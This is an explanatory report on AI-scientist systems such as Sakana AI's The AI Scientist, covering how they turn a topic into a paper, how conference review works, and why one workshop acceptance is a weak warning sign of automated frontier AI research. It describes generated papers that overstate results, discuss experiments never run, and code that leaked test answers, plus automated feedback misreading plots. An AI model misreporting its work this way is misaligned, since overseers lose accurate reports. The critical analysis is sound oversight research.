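# AI-scientist systems with peer-reviewed papers, and why acceptance is a poor sign of frontier research automation

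## What is an AI-scientist system, and what does it mean for a paper to be accepted?

An AI-scientist system is software that chains language models and other tools together to turn a broad research topic into a complete research paper. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, respond to a prompt with text, which can include computer code. A person supplies the topic, which may be as loose as the theme of a meeting. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built one such system, The AI Scientist, with university researchers in Canada and Britain. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that one of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* mentions similar claims by two other groups. The Autoscience Institute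 says that workshops accepted its system's papers even earlier, and the company Intology claims that a main conference accepted a paper by its system Zochi.

An AI-scientist system covers all of a researcher's job. Scientists had long used AI, but mostly for single tasks, such as predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. A coding assistant that writes a researcher's scripts also covers only part of the job. Machine learning, the study of how computers learn from data, is a convenient field for trying AI-scientist systems because its experiments typically run entirely on a computer.

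A machine-learning paper goes through seven stages, whoever does the work. It starts with an idea that an experiment could test, for example that a certain change to the training procedure will make a model more accurate on new data. A literature search shows whether somebody has already tried it. The third stage is writing code that trains the model with and without the change. The experiments are runs of that code, repeated under different settings so that the result does not depend on luck. Analysis turns the logs into plots and tables. The sixth stage is writing the paper, in a standard format with citations, and the last is review, in which other researchers judge whether the work is sound. The AI Scientist imitates review by having a language model score the manuscript at the end of its process, but that score has no standing at a conference, where human organisers decide what to accept.

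The definition doesn't specify what work people do alongside the software. They may run it many times and submit only the best results, check the code, or answer the reviewers themselves. Two "AI-written" papers can therefore involve very different amounts of human work.

### How machine-learning conferences review papers

The prestigious places to publish in computer science are conferences, whereas in most sciences they are journals. The two conferences that matter most for the papers discussed here are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

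Review at these conferences is blind, so reviewers do not know who wrote the paper. They are researchers in the same field who review papers alongside their own work. According to ICLR's fact sheet (2025), 18,325 reviewers handled an average of 2.6 papers each for that year's main conference, and nearly every paper received at least three reviews. ICLR's guide for reviewers lists four questions to settle before recommending acceptance or rejection: what problem the paper tackles, whether it motivates its approach and places it well in the literature, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the result adds valuable knowledge to the field. A paper does not have to beat the best existing method to be accepted.

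Each reviewer writes an assessment and gives a numerical score. On the scale used for The AI Scientist's workshop paper, a 6 meant "weak accept" and a 7 "accept". At the ICLR main conference, authors can then reply and revise the paper, and reviewers can change their scores. In 2025 this discussion raised the average score from 4.78 to 5.14.

Reviewers' scores alone do not decide whether a paper is accepted. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and discussion and writes a meta-review, summarising them and recommending acceptance or rejection, with reasons. Under ICLR's *Area Chair Guidelines*, more senior chairs also take part in the final decision, and the area chair must meet the reviewers to discuss any borderline paper. So "passed peer review" can mean that a paper earned good scores, that the organisers accepted it, or that it was published.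 The AI Scientist's paper earned good scores, and its makers then withdrew it as planned, although the workshop's organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

Reviewers judge a paper mainly from its text. Under ICLR's guide, they need not read the supplementary material, and running the authors' code is not among their listed tasks. A reviewer can notice that a conclusion does not follow from a table, but it is much harder to notice that a faulty program produced the table's numbers. Acceptance is therefore better evidence about a paper's argument than about its experiments.

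Reviewers also often disagree. Lu and colleagues use figures from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, that measured how consistently human reviewers judge the same submissions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the agreement rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 0.66, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The false-negative rate was 0.52, so a second set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the papers that the first set accepted. A single acceptance is therefore a noisy measure of a paper's quality, even at a strict venue.

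### Main conference, workshop and tiny papers

The main conference is the selective track, and it is archival, meaning its papers enter the permanent record as formal publications. ACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2025) describes a two-step process. A paper first receives at least three reviews and a meta-review through a shared reviewing service. Its authors then choose whether to submit it to the conference, where the program chairs decide whether to accept it. Papers not accepted to the main conference can still appear in Findings, a companion publication.

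Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, each with one theme and its own organisers, reviewers and standards. *Workshops at ICLR 2025* lists 40 workshops, chosen from 122 proposals, whose organisers expected about 3,685 submissions in total. Workshops also have a different purpose from the main track. *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025* asks organisers to encourage ongoing or novel work and to give junior researchers a way in. One workshop that year, MLMP, was on machine learning for processes that span several scales. Its *Reviewer Guide* says the workshop is for "supporting work in progress rather than selectivity".

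The AI Scientist's papers went to the workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), which collects negative results, cases in which a deep-learning method (one that uses large neural networks) fell short of what earlier work had suggested. Full submissions could be at most four pages long. Under ICBINB's guidelines, reviewers assess scientific rigour, novelty, clarity and fit with the theme, and they may skip the appendix. Because these reviewers were judging short papers about failures, a score of 6 from them is not equivalent to a 6 from the main conference.

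Tiny papers are even shorter, with a limit of two pages at ICBINB. ICLR started a separate track for them in 2023 to attract under-represented and inexperienced researchers who might lack the resources for a full paper. The format moved into the workshops in 2025, as ICLR's *Tiny Papers in 2025* explains. A modest theoretical result or a follow-up experiment on someone else's paper would qualify. The rules have since tightened. In *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, Araujo, Dieng and colleagues bar AI-generated papers from the tiny and short tracks, and they ask any workshop open to AI authors to describe what the AI will do and how humans will check it. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions. Organisers had practical reasons to worry about such papers. In its retrospective on the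 2026 reviews, ICLR reports rejecting papers outright after finding that they cited publications that do not exist.

The acceptance rates differ widely between the tracks.

| Venue | Submissions | Accepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBINB workshop, ICLR 2025 | 43 reviewed | not stated | 70% | Lu and colleagues |
| ICLR 2025 main conference | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% | ICLR |
| ICLR 2026 main conference | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% | ICLR |
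| ACL 2025 main conference | 8,360 | 1,699 | 20.3% | ACL |
| ACL 2025 Findings | same 8,360 | 1,392 | 16.7% | ACL |

These percentages are rough because they depend on which submissions are counted. ICLR's 27.4% for 2026 counts every valid submission, including 5,042 that were withdrawn. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 39% were accepted. ACL's 20.3% rises to 31% if one counts only the 5,501 papers whose authors put them forward after the first round. Even these higher rates are far below 70%. Acceptance rates also don't directly measure quality, since they depend on who chose to submit. Still, a workshop that accepts most submissions is filtering out weak papers, while a main conference is choosing among papers whose authors mostly thought them good enough for a top venue.

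### Frontier research automation, and why a government might want warning of it

Frontier research automation means using AI to do the research and engineering that leading developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use to improve their next models. The "frontier" is the set of most capable models at a given time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide this work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. These steps resemble the stages of a paper, but they include jobs such as spreading an experiment across many machines and monitoring a large training run for signs of failure. Automation comes in degrees. A company might use AI only to suggest hypotheses, or it might hand whole projects to teams of AI agents, and it could move from one to the other gradually.

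The concern is that AI progress could accelerate as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, because each improved system can speed up work on the next. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether this loop could compress years of progress into months. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their argument depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares the growth in automated research labour with the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement. With full automation, progress slows if *r* is below 1, continues at the same pace if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Estimates from historical data for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace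 would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

That condition is far from certain. The estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and the same paper lists several things that could slow the loop: a shortage of computing power for experiments, a shortage of training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that take months regardless of the researchers' skill. A warning would still be useful without the extreme scenario. Any large acceleration leaves less time to notice a dangerous capability, agree on a response and put safeguards in place, because legislatures and regulators do not speed up along with the research.

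Automation can also weaken oversight inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers produce more code and more decisions to check. If a company employs fewer human researchers as a result, or if those who remain lose their detailed knowledge of the systems, the checking falls behind. Automation could also narrow the gap, because AI tools can help with the checking and machines leave fuller logs than people do. Nobody yet has the data to say which effect is larger.

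Governments are badly placed to monitor the automation of AI research, because companies use their newest systems internally first and much of it could happen before outsiders learn of it. Some developers do publish figures. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reviews metrics from two companies and points out that neither has proposed a level at which those metrics would trigger limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that forecasters also lack real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability.

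An accepted paper looks like a convenient proxy for research automation because acceptance is a public, dated event and people outside the company have judged the work. Researchers already cite acceptance as evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues include a workshop acceptance in their account of how far automation has come, calling it "an early proof of concept". Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind The AI Scientist, is a co-author of that paper. It would be easy to go from citing such an event to using it as a trigger in policy.

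A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that obliges a government to act, for example by opening an investigation or demanding information from a company. Fixing the event beforehand means officials don't have to argue about whether things are serious when they have the least time to do so. A false alarm is when the trigger fires but the hazard is absent. It wastes staff time, loses goodwill, and makes people take the next alarm less seriously. A missed alarm is when the hazard arrives but the trigger hasn't fired, and a trigger that fires too late to act on is no better in practice. If the event is well chosen, a government can make the condition looser or stricter to reduce one kind of error while accepting more of the other, but an event that has little to do with the hazard can easily lead to both.

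We therefore need to ask separately what the accepted papers show about the systems that produced them, and whether an acceptance would have given a government timely warning of frontier research automation.

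## How does such a system get from a topic to a finished paper?

The AI Scientist is the easiest of these systems to examine because Sakana AI and its university partners have released its code and its prompts (the written instructions that the program sends to a language model). *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes the template-based version, which modifies experiment code that humans supply. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) introduces the template-free version, which writes its own experiment code and produced the paper that passed workshop review. The 2026 article in Nature covers both. Each version is an ordinary program that sends text to existing language models, runs the code they return and saves the results for the next step.

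### The template-based version

A person first writes a template, a small working experiment that trains a simple model and measures its performance. The template also includes plotting code and a blank conference paper with section headings. Lu and colleagues built three templates. One trains diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on simple two-dimensional shapes. Another trains a small language model on Shakespeare and other text. The third is about grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. Each run also gets one or two sample ideas, such as changing the learning rate (the size of the step the model takes at each update).

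The program then asks a language model for new ideas. The prompt describes the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student" and includes the template's code and an archive of every idea so far, so that the next one will be different. The model returns a title, an experimental plan and its own ratings, from 1 to 10, of how interesting, feasible and novel the idea is. It has three rounds to revise each idea.

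The model then checks whether each idea is novel. It can run up to ten searches on Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and it sees the abstracts of the top ten results each time. If it finds a paper that overlaps heavily with the idea, the program drops the idea. Each model judges its own ideas, which, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, makes it hard to compare how novel different models' ideas really were. In the diffusion runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49 of its 51 ideas as novel, while Llama 3.1 405B, which wrote the worst papers, passed only 31 of its own.

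For the experiments, the program uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that edits files on a language model's instructions. Aider plans up to five experiments and changes the template's code to run the first. Each run has a two-hour limit. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code. After a successful run, Aider writes notes in a journal and revises the plan for the next experiment based on the result. When the experiments are finished, it edits the plotting script and describes what each figure contains.

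Aider also writes the paper, filling in the blank sections from the introduction to the conclusion. It is prompted to use only results from the notes and figures. The related-work section comes next, with up to 20 rounds of literature search. The program copies in the bibliographic entries so that the model doesn't have to produce them from memory. Another pass cuts repetition. Finally, the program compiles the paper in LaTeX, the field's typesetting language, with up to five rounds to correct errors.

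A batch of about fifty ideas took roughly 12 hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Lu and colleagues put the cost at about $10 to $15 per paper. Many ideas never became papers. The Nature article's supplement gives these completion counts:

| Language model | Diffusion (51 ideas) | Language modelling (52 ideas) | Grokking (51 ideas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 15 | 12 |
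| DeepSeek Coder | 28 | 19 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20 | 19 | 27 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned just over half of its ideas into papers. A paper counted as complete if it compiled into a readable file, so the counts partly measure skill at typesetting. GPT-4o wrote the second-best papers, but many of its papers didn't compile because it struggled with LaTeX.

A paper that compiles can still be wrong. Lu and colleagues examined one diffusion paper, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", in detail. It proposed splitting the network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for local detail, with the local branch working on an enlarged version of the input. In the code, however, the local branch used only the first two dimensions of the enlarged input, so the enlargement had no real effect. The main numbers in the paper matched the experiment logs exactly, but the interpretation was less reliable.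 On one dataset the error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, and the paper called this a 3.3% improvement. It also misstated the type of chip used, information the model had no access to. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it worked.

A worse problem arose in the language-modelling template, where the generated code sometimes showed the model the text it was supposed to predict next. The resulting scores were high, but they didn't show how well the model could predict text.

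### The template-free version

Yamada and colleagues changed two features of the template-based version: it needs a new template for every topic, and it follows one line of experiments, so a poor early choice affects everything after it.

The template-free version starts from a description of the topic, which can be a workshop's call for papers. A language model writes a proposal much like a short grant application, with a hypothesis, related work, planned experiments and risks. It must search the literature at least once before finalising the idea. A language model then writes the first experiment as a single-file Python program that must run from start to finish unattended. The model is instructed to start with a simple baseline and to save the data in a prescribed way, so that later steps can find the numbers.

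The system doesn't develop this one program step by step. It uses tree search: it tries many versions of an experiment, each derived from an earlier one, and extends the promising ones. Every version is a node in the tree, which stores the program together with its plan, results, error messages and plots. A node goes through the following steps:

1. A language model writes a plan and the code.
2. The system runs the code. If it crashes, the system labels the node "buggy" and saves the error message.
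3. If the code runs, the system plots the results and sends the plots to a vision-language model, which can interpret images. If that model finds a problem, such as a missing legend or a misleading graph, the node is also buggy.
4. If neither check finds a problem, the node is "non-buggy".

"Non-buggy" therefore means that the program ran and its plots looked right, so a program that tests the wrong thing can still be labeled non-buggy.

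The system then picks several nodes to extend at once. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and uses a language model to repair it. Otherwise it picks a non-buggy node to improve, using best-first search, in which a language model compares the candidates' results, training curves and plots, and the system extends the one the model rates best.

The search goes through four stages. Stage 1 looks for any working prototype and ends when one runs. Stage 2 tunes hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. It ends when training is stable and the code has worked on at least two datasets. According to the supplement to the Nature article, however, the code must beat the baseline on measures chosen by a language model before this stage ends. Stage 3 carries out the main research plan until its budget of nodes runs out. If experiments finish well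 before the time limit, the system suggests making them more complex. Stage 4 runs ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to see how much it mattered. It also ends when its budget runs out.

After each stage, a language model selects the best node as the starting point for the next stage. The system also repeats the selected experiment with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance elements such as a network's starting values. Separate nodes then calculate averages and standard deviations across these runs. Because these statistics come later, the prompt for finding problems in an experiment includes an instruction never to criticise a lack of statistical rigour.

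For the workshop papers, the system was limited to 21 nodes in Stage 1 and 12 in each of the other three stages, with at most an hour of running time per node and about 15 hours for the whole paper. It runs several nodes at a time, since 57 full-hour nodes would take 57 hours if run one after another. The researchers set the probability of choosing a buggy node to 1, so repairs always came before improvements, with at most three repairs in a row. In later runs they lowered that probability to 0.2.

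Writing is simpler than in the template-based version. A language model condenses the experiment records, and a script combines the results into final figures. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, then writes the whole paper in one pass and revises it. During revision, the vision-language model checks that captions match their figures. For the workshop, humans wrote a special prompt with the page limit and a note that negative or inconclusive findings were welcome.

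The language models listed in the Nature article's methods section are not the ones that produced the workshop papers. The section lists OpenAI's o3 for generating ideas and criticising code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for writing code, and GPT-4o for checking images. But that version of Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, a month after Yamada and colleagues reported the workshop result. The supplement also lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code, which almost certainly wrote the workshop experiments. The version of o3 dates from mid-April 2025, so it probably also came too late. A reader who relies on the methods section would therefore overestimate how strong the models behind the workshop paper were.

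### One idea through the four stages

Lu and colleagues publish the records of a template-free run from August 2025, several months after the workshop. The idea in that run was Attribute-Jacobian Regularization (AJR), a way to stop a model from relying on misleading shortcuts. For example, if most of the 3s in a set of handwritten digits are red, a network may learn to recognise red instead of the shape of a 3, and it will then fail on a green 3.

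AJR adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise. If ℓ is the ordinary error and α controls how strongly an image is coloured, training minimises

ℓ + λ‖∂ℓ/∂α‖²

The second term is large when a small change in colour causes a large change in the error, and λ sets the term's weight. The term is zero for a network that ignores colour. To test the method, the system split the images into groups by digit and colour and reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network did worst.

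In Stage 1, the system tested AJR with a small network on coloured digits. Three nodes reached worst-group accuracies of 0.70, 0.95 and 0.96, so the result depended heavily on how the code implemented the idea. In its summary, the system called even 0.70 a significant improvement, although the key results included no baseline from ordinary training.

In stage 2, the system tried different learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, and added a dataset of coloured clothing images. With the best settings, AJR scored 0.954 on the digits, against 0.944 for ordinary training, and 0.311 on the clothing, against 0.315.

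For Stage 3, the system redesigned the method and added CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, which it tinted in warm or cool colours. On the digits and the clothing, every method now scored a perfect 1.0, including ordinary training. A perfect score for the baseline suggests that the test had become too easy, perhaps because the colours still gave the answer away. In any case, these two datasets could no longer show whether AJR helped. CIFAR-10 still could:

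| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.103 |
| AJR, linear schedule | 0.9165 | 0.815 | 0.1015 |
| AJR, cosine schedule | 0.901 | 0.798 | 0.103 |
| AJR, multi-scale | 0.8665 | 0.711 | 0.1555 |

One variant of AJR was better than ordinary training by a margin too small to mean much, and the multi-scale variant was clearly the worst. But the automatic feedback on the plots described the multi-scale variant as improving robustness and having a lower gap than the others, the opposite of what the numbers in the same record show. Another comment in that record correctly noted little or no improvement. The system's later decisions draw on this kind of feedback, so a misread graph can change the direction of the research.

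Stage 4 produced ten ablation results, but the supplement includes only one, which compares four ways of setting λ during training. Keeping λ fixed was a strong choice. But the plan had also replaced the original penalty with one on the model's predictions, and overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.44, compared with about 0.9 in Stage 3. An ablation is meant to change one thing and hold the rest constant. With so much else different, this one does little to explain the Stage 3 results.

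The run shows that the software can take an idea through a sensible sequence of experiments without help. It also shows that the software can complete stages and write confident summaries while the evidence for the idea stays weak.

### The automated reviewer

The last component, an automated reviewer, scores the finished paper. In the Nature version, the reviewer is o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, with the NeurIPS conference's reviewing guidelines in its prompt. It writes five separate reviews, each with scores, strengths, weaknesses and a decision, then acts as an area chair and combines them into a meta-review. It reads only the paper's text, not the code or experiment logs, and doesn't search the literature, so it can't independently check whether the results are correct or the idea is new.

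Lu and colleagues tested how well it predicts human decisions by running it on papers submitted to ICLR. They separated 1,000 papers from 2017–2024, whose decisions o4-mini might have seen in training, from papers submitted in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Wrongly accepted (false-positive rate) | Wrongly rejected (false-negative rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
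| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated, 2017–2024 papers | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated, 2025 papers | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

"Wrongly" here means in disagreement with the human decision. The claim that the automated reviewer performs about as well as people is based on its balanced accuracy, which matches that of the human committees. The researchers say this comparison is inexact because the human figures come from a different conference with different papers.

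However, the automated reviewer is much more likely than a second human committee to accept a paper that humans rejected. Suppose humans accept 32 out of 100 submissions, as ICLR did in 2025. At the 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 27 of those 32, but also about 35 of the other 68. More than half of the papers it accepted would be ones humans had rejected. That is a serious fault in a filter for machine-written papers, because the main worry about such papers is that weak ones will get through.

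The reviewer's leniency also depends on its prompt. In a smaller test, Lu and colleagues added an instruction to reject when uncertain. The false-positive rate fell from 0.45 to 0.18, but the false-negative rate rose from 0.15 to 0.41. They kept the original prompt because the change made little difference to overall performance, but they did adjust it for the workshop papers. With the standard prompt, the reviewer rated all three submissions below the bar for a conference. With a prompt calibrated for workshops, it rated one above the bar, the one the human reviewers favoured. Three papers are too few to show that the adjusted prompt works in general.

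Changing the reviewer's underlying model also changes the scores. The 2024 reviewer used GPT-4o and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 38 diffusion papers an average of 3.8 out of 10, with a top score of 6, or "weak accept". Lu and colleagues concluded that the system could produce papers above the acceptance threshold of a top conference, as judged by their reviewer. The o4-mini reviewer gave what appears to be nearly the same batch, now 37 papers, an average of 3.0 and a top score of 4. No paper from any of the three templates scored above 5, so the 2024 claim does not hold under the o4-mini reviewer.

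### Do better models and more search produce better papers?

Lu and colleagues report that papers improve as the underlying language models improve. They ran the system with models released between 2023 and mid-2025, from GPT-4 to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models (P < 0.00001), and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). It rated the average paper from recent models close to the borderline for a workshop. The researchers take this as strong evidence that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

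Each template-free point on that graph averages only six papers, two write-ups for each of three ideas, and each template-based point averages only three. Two write-ups of the same idea share its strengths and flaws, so a model's score depends on how three ideas turned out. The overall trend is more convincing than any single comparison between models.

The second claim is that more search helps. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and gave Stages 3 and 4 a combined budget of 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes. Scores were higher with larger budgets, although the graph's vertical axis runs only from 3.2 to 4.0 on a ten-point scale. The graph gives a sample size of 30 for each budget, but these are five scores from the automated reviewer for each of only six papers, again from three ideas. Repeated scoring reduces the noise in each paper's score but doesn't show how the system would do with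 other ideas, so the error bars make the result look more certain than it is.

Both claims also depend entirely on the automated reviewer. Some improvement is very plausible, since a model that programs better writes fewer broken experiments and a longer search has more results to choose from. But a reviewer that only reads the paper can't tell better science from better writing. Language models also choose which nodes to extend, partly by how good the plots look, and another language model then scores the result. More search could therefore produce papers that appeal more to language models without being more accurate. To test this, human reviewers would have to check both the code and the text of papers from old and new models.

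### What the software does and what comes from outside

Within a single template-free run, the software does the following without human help:

- proposes ideas and searches the literature for similar work
- writes, runs and repairs the experiment code
- chooses which versions of an experiment to develop
- plots and summarises the results
- writes, revises and typesets the paper
- scores the finished paper

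The rest comes from outside:

- The topic, as a workshop description or, in the template-based version, a working experiment with its plotting code.
- The foundation models, the large general-purpose models that do the writing and coding. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic trained them, and nothing in the process improves them.
- The prompts, which set the models' roles, the format of the code and the advice for each section of the paper.
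- The order of the stages and most of the rules for moving between them.
- Datasets. The prompt lists ten examples from Hugging Face, a public repository, with code for loading them. If a project needs data from elsewhere, people download it and write instructions for using it.
- Computers, software libraries, and the limits on time and number of nodes.
- The decision about which finished papers, if any, to send to a conference.

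## What did the first fully AI-generated paper to pass review show?

The AI Scientist's developers picked three papers by its template-free version and submitted them to ICBINB, an ICLR 2025 workshop for negative results. One scored well enough for acceptance. The developers have since released that paper, its code, two of its three reviews and their own criticism of it, so outsiders can check the result in some detail.

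### How the experiment worked

The experiment's subjects were the reviewers, so the researchers first got approval from the University of British Columbia's research ethics board. ICLR's leadership and the workshop's organisers also agreed to take part. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the researchers settled on three papers after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

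The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew that a few submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing any paper that might be. The researchers had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three papers after review, whatever the scores, because the field had not yet decided whether AI-generated papers should appear in the same venues as human ones. No human edited the papers. Lu and colleagues add that they submitted to no other venue. One success would mean much less if they had tried ten workshops and reported only the one that went well.

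The blinding wasn't perfect. A reviewer who knows that some papers are AI-generated may read every paper more suspiciously or guess which ones are. But the organisers probably couldn't have avoided this without deceiving people, and neither published review of the successful paper mentions AI.

### What "passed" means here

The successful paper, *Compositional Regularization* (2025), received review scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33. That put it in the top 45% of submissions, or roughly 19th out of 43, at a workshop that accepted about 30. The other two papers did not pass review.

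The organisers knew the researchers would withdraw the paper, so they skipped the meta-review. Sakana AI therefore defines "passing" as an average score above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and acknowledges that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper.

In practice this gap is small, since the organisers expected to accept the paper. Still, Lu and colleagues list it as "Accepted" in their supplement, and the title of the 2025 announcement calls it a "publication", although the organisers never made a formal decision and the workshop never published it. In their abstract, the researchers claim only that the paper passed "the first round of peer review".

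### How people chose the three papers

In its announcement, Sakana AI described the human role as giving the system a broad topic and picking three papers to submit. The later account by Lu and colleagues shows that people did more selection than this, choosing among the ideas, then among several attempts at the experiments, then among several write-ups.

| Submitted paper | Ideas | Experiment attempts | Write-ups | Outcome |
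|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25 | 8 | 24 | Scores of 6, 7 and 6 |
| Label noise and calibration | the same 25 | 6 | 7 | Fell short |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Fell short |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 | 1 of 3 passed |

The researchers applied three checks along the way:

- Fit with the workshop. People asked whether an idea matched the call for papers, and also whether current language models could realistically carry it out.
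- Working and faithful code. They dropped an attempt if its code crashed, if the experiment didn't test the stated hypothesis, or if the search had no successful node in Stage 1 or Stage 2.
- Polish. They looked for broken citations, missing figures, unclear legends, duplicated graphics and papers that broke the page limit.

Only the third of these is clerical. Much of a supervisor's work with a new PhD student is judging whether an idea is feasible and whether an experiment tests what it is supposed to.

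The checks also let errors through. The paper on label noise, about how wrong labels in the training data affect a model's confidence in its predictions, went to the workshop with question marks in place of several citations, although the checks were meant to cover broken citations. Both published reviews gave it a 3, a clear rejection, and one reviewer noticed the question marks and called the paper a late draft. The paper also discussed the effect of temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting overconfident predictions, but it had no results to discuss because the system wrote the code and never ran it. Either the people checking missed these problems or the other six write-ups looked worse.

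People also influenced the inputs. For the applied paper, the researchers changed the prompt to steer the system towards fields such as finance, agriculture and public health. They chose several real-world datasets from Kaggle, a dataset-hosting website, including one of crop pests and diseases and one of chest X-rays. They then selected one of 136 ideas that suited the pest data. They cut that dataset to a tenth of its size to speed up the experiments, but the finished paper gives the full size, 25,126 images.

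The special writing prompt for this workshop welcomed negative findings and gave advice for each section of the paper. The introduction could present negative results, pitfalls or partial improvements as the paper's contribution, and the conclusion should draw lessons to help others avoid similar problems. *Compositional Regularization* follows this advice closely. Its last sentence recommends openly reporting "negative or inconclusive results", a phrase that also appears in the prompt. This isn't improper, since human authors also read the call for papers, but it means that people told the system how to present failed experiments to an audience that wanted to hear about them.

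### Did the filtering only save money?

Lu and colleagues answer the worry about selection by arguing that, without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with many others and at a greater total cost.

This is a good reply if the question is who wrote the papers. The software wrote every sentence and every line of code in the accepted paper, and that would be true even if the researchers had picked it from a thousand manuscripts.

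This doesn't show whether the system can tell its good work from its bad. The figures in the table suggest that each stage started from the single result selected in the stage before. The accepted paper would then be one of 24 write-ups of one of 8 attempts at one of 25 ideas. If the system had followed up every idea and every attempt in the same way, it would have made 200 attempts at experiments and written 4,800 manuscripts to be sure of including this one, and somebody would still have had to find it. So "greater total cost" is accurate, but a large part of that cost would be the time experts spent reading bad papers, which an automated researcher is supposed to save.

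The researchers could have made the system cheaper by having it write up each experiment only once. But then it might well have produced one of the other 23 versions, and nobody knows how reviewers would have scored those.

The automated reviewer could in principle select the papers, and with its workshop prompt it did favour the right one. But it was choosing among three papers that, by the researchers' account, people had already selected. The test would have been more convincing if the automated reviewer had ranked all 37 write-ups and the researchers had submitted its top three without reading them.

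The same figures don't give us the system's success rate either. One of the three submitted papers passed, but people had chosen those three as the best, so the one-in-three rate reflects their selection as well as the system's ability. If they had any skill at choosing, the system's own rate would be lower.

One in 37 isn't a reliable success rate either. Using it means counting the 34 unsubmitted write-ups as failures, though no reviewer saw them. Of those, 23 were written for the same project as the accepted paper, and some might have scored just as well. The figure also leaves out the ideas and experiment attempts that people dropped before the system wrote them up. And the 37 write-ups seem to describe only three experiments, not 37 separate attempts at research. To measure a success rate, the researchers would have needed to fix the number of runs in advance and send reviewers either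 every paper or a random sample.

### What the accepted paper claims

Compositional generalisation is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Somebody who knows what 3, 7 and + mean can work out 3+7 without having seen that sum before. Neural networks are often bad at this, and the system proposed adding a penalty during training to improve them.

The network in the paper is an LSTM (short for "long short-term memory"), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory of what it has read. This memory is a list of numbers known as the hidden state. If h(t) is the hidden state after symbol t, and the sequence has T symbols, the penalty in the paper is

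L_comp = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖²

This is the average squared change in the hidden state from one symbol to the next. As in the AJR example, λ sets the weight of the penalty during training. The hypothesis was that a network whose memory changes smoothly would build its answer from parts and so handle new combinations better.

The system tested the penalty on simple arithmetic, generating 1,000 expressions such as 3+4 and 7*2 for training and another 200 for testing. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test answers right to within 0.5 of the true value. Larger values of λ reduced the penalty term, so the memory appeared to be changing more smoothly, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. Accuracy also fell as the system added more kinds of operators, with or without the penalty. The paper concludes that a penalty of this kind may conflict with the network's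 main objective, and recommends looking for other methods.

The original plan was more ambitious. The system's proposal, which Lu and colleagues reproduce, was to show "significant improvements" on SCAN and COGS, two standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, and then to try machine translation and other language tasks. It also included a comparison of the penalty with competing methods. None of this is in the paper. Its only task is arithmetic, and its subject changed from "Enhancing Compositional Generalization" to "Unexpected Obstacles".

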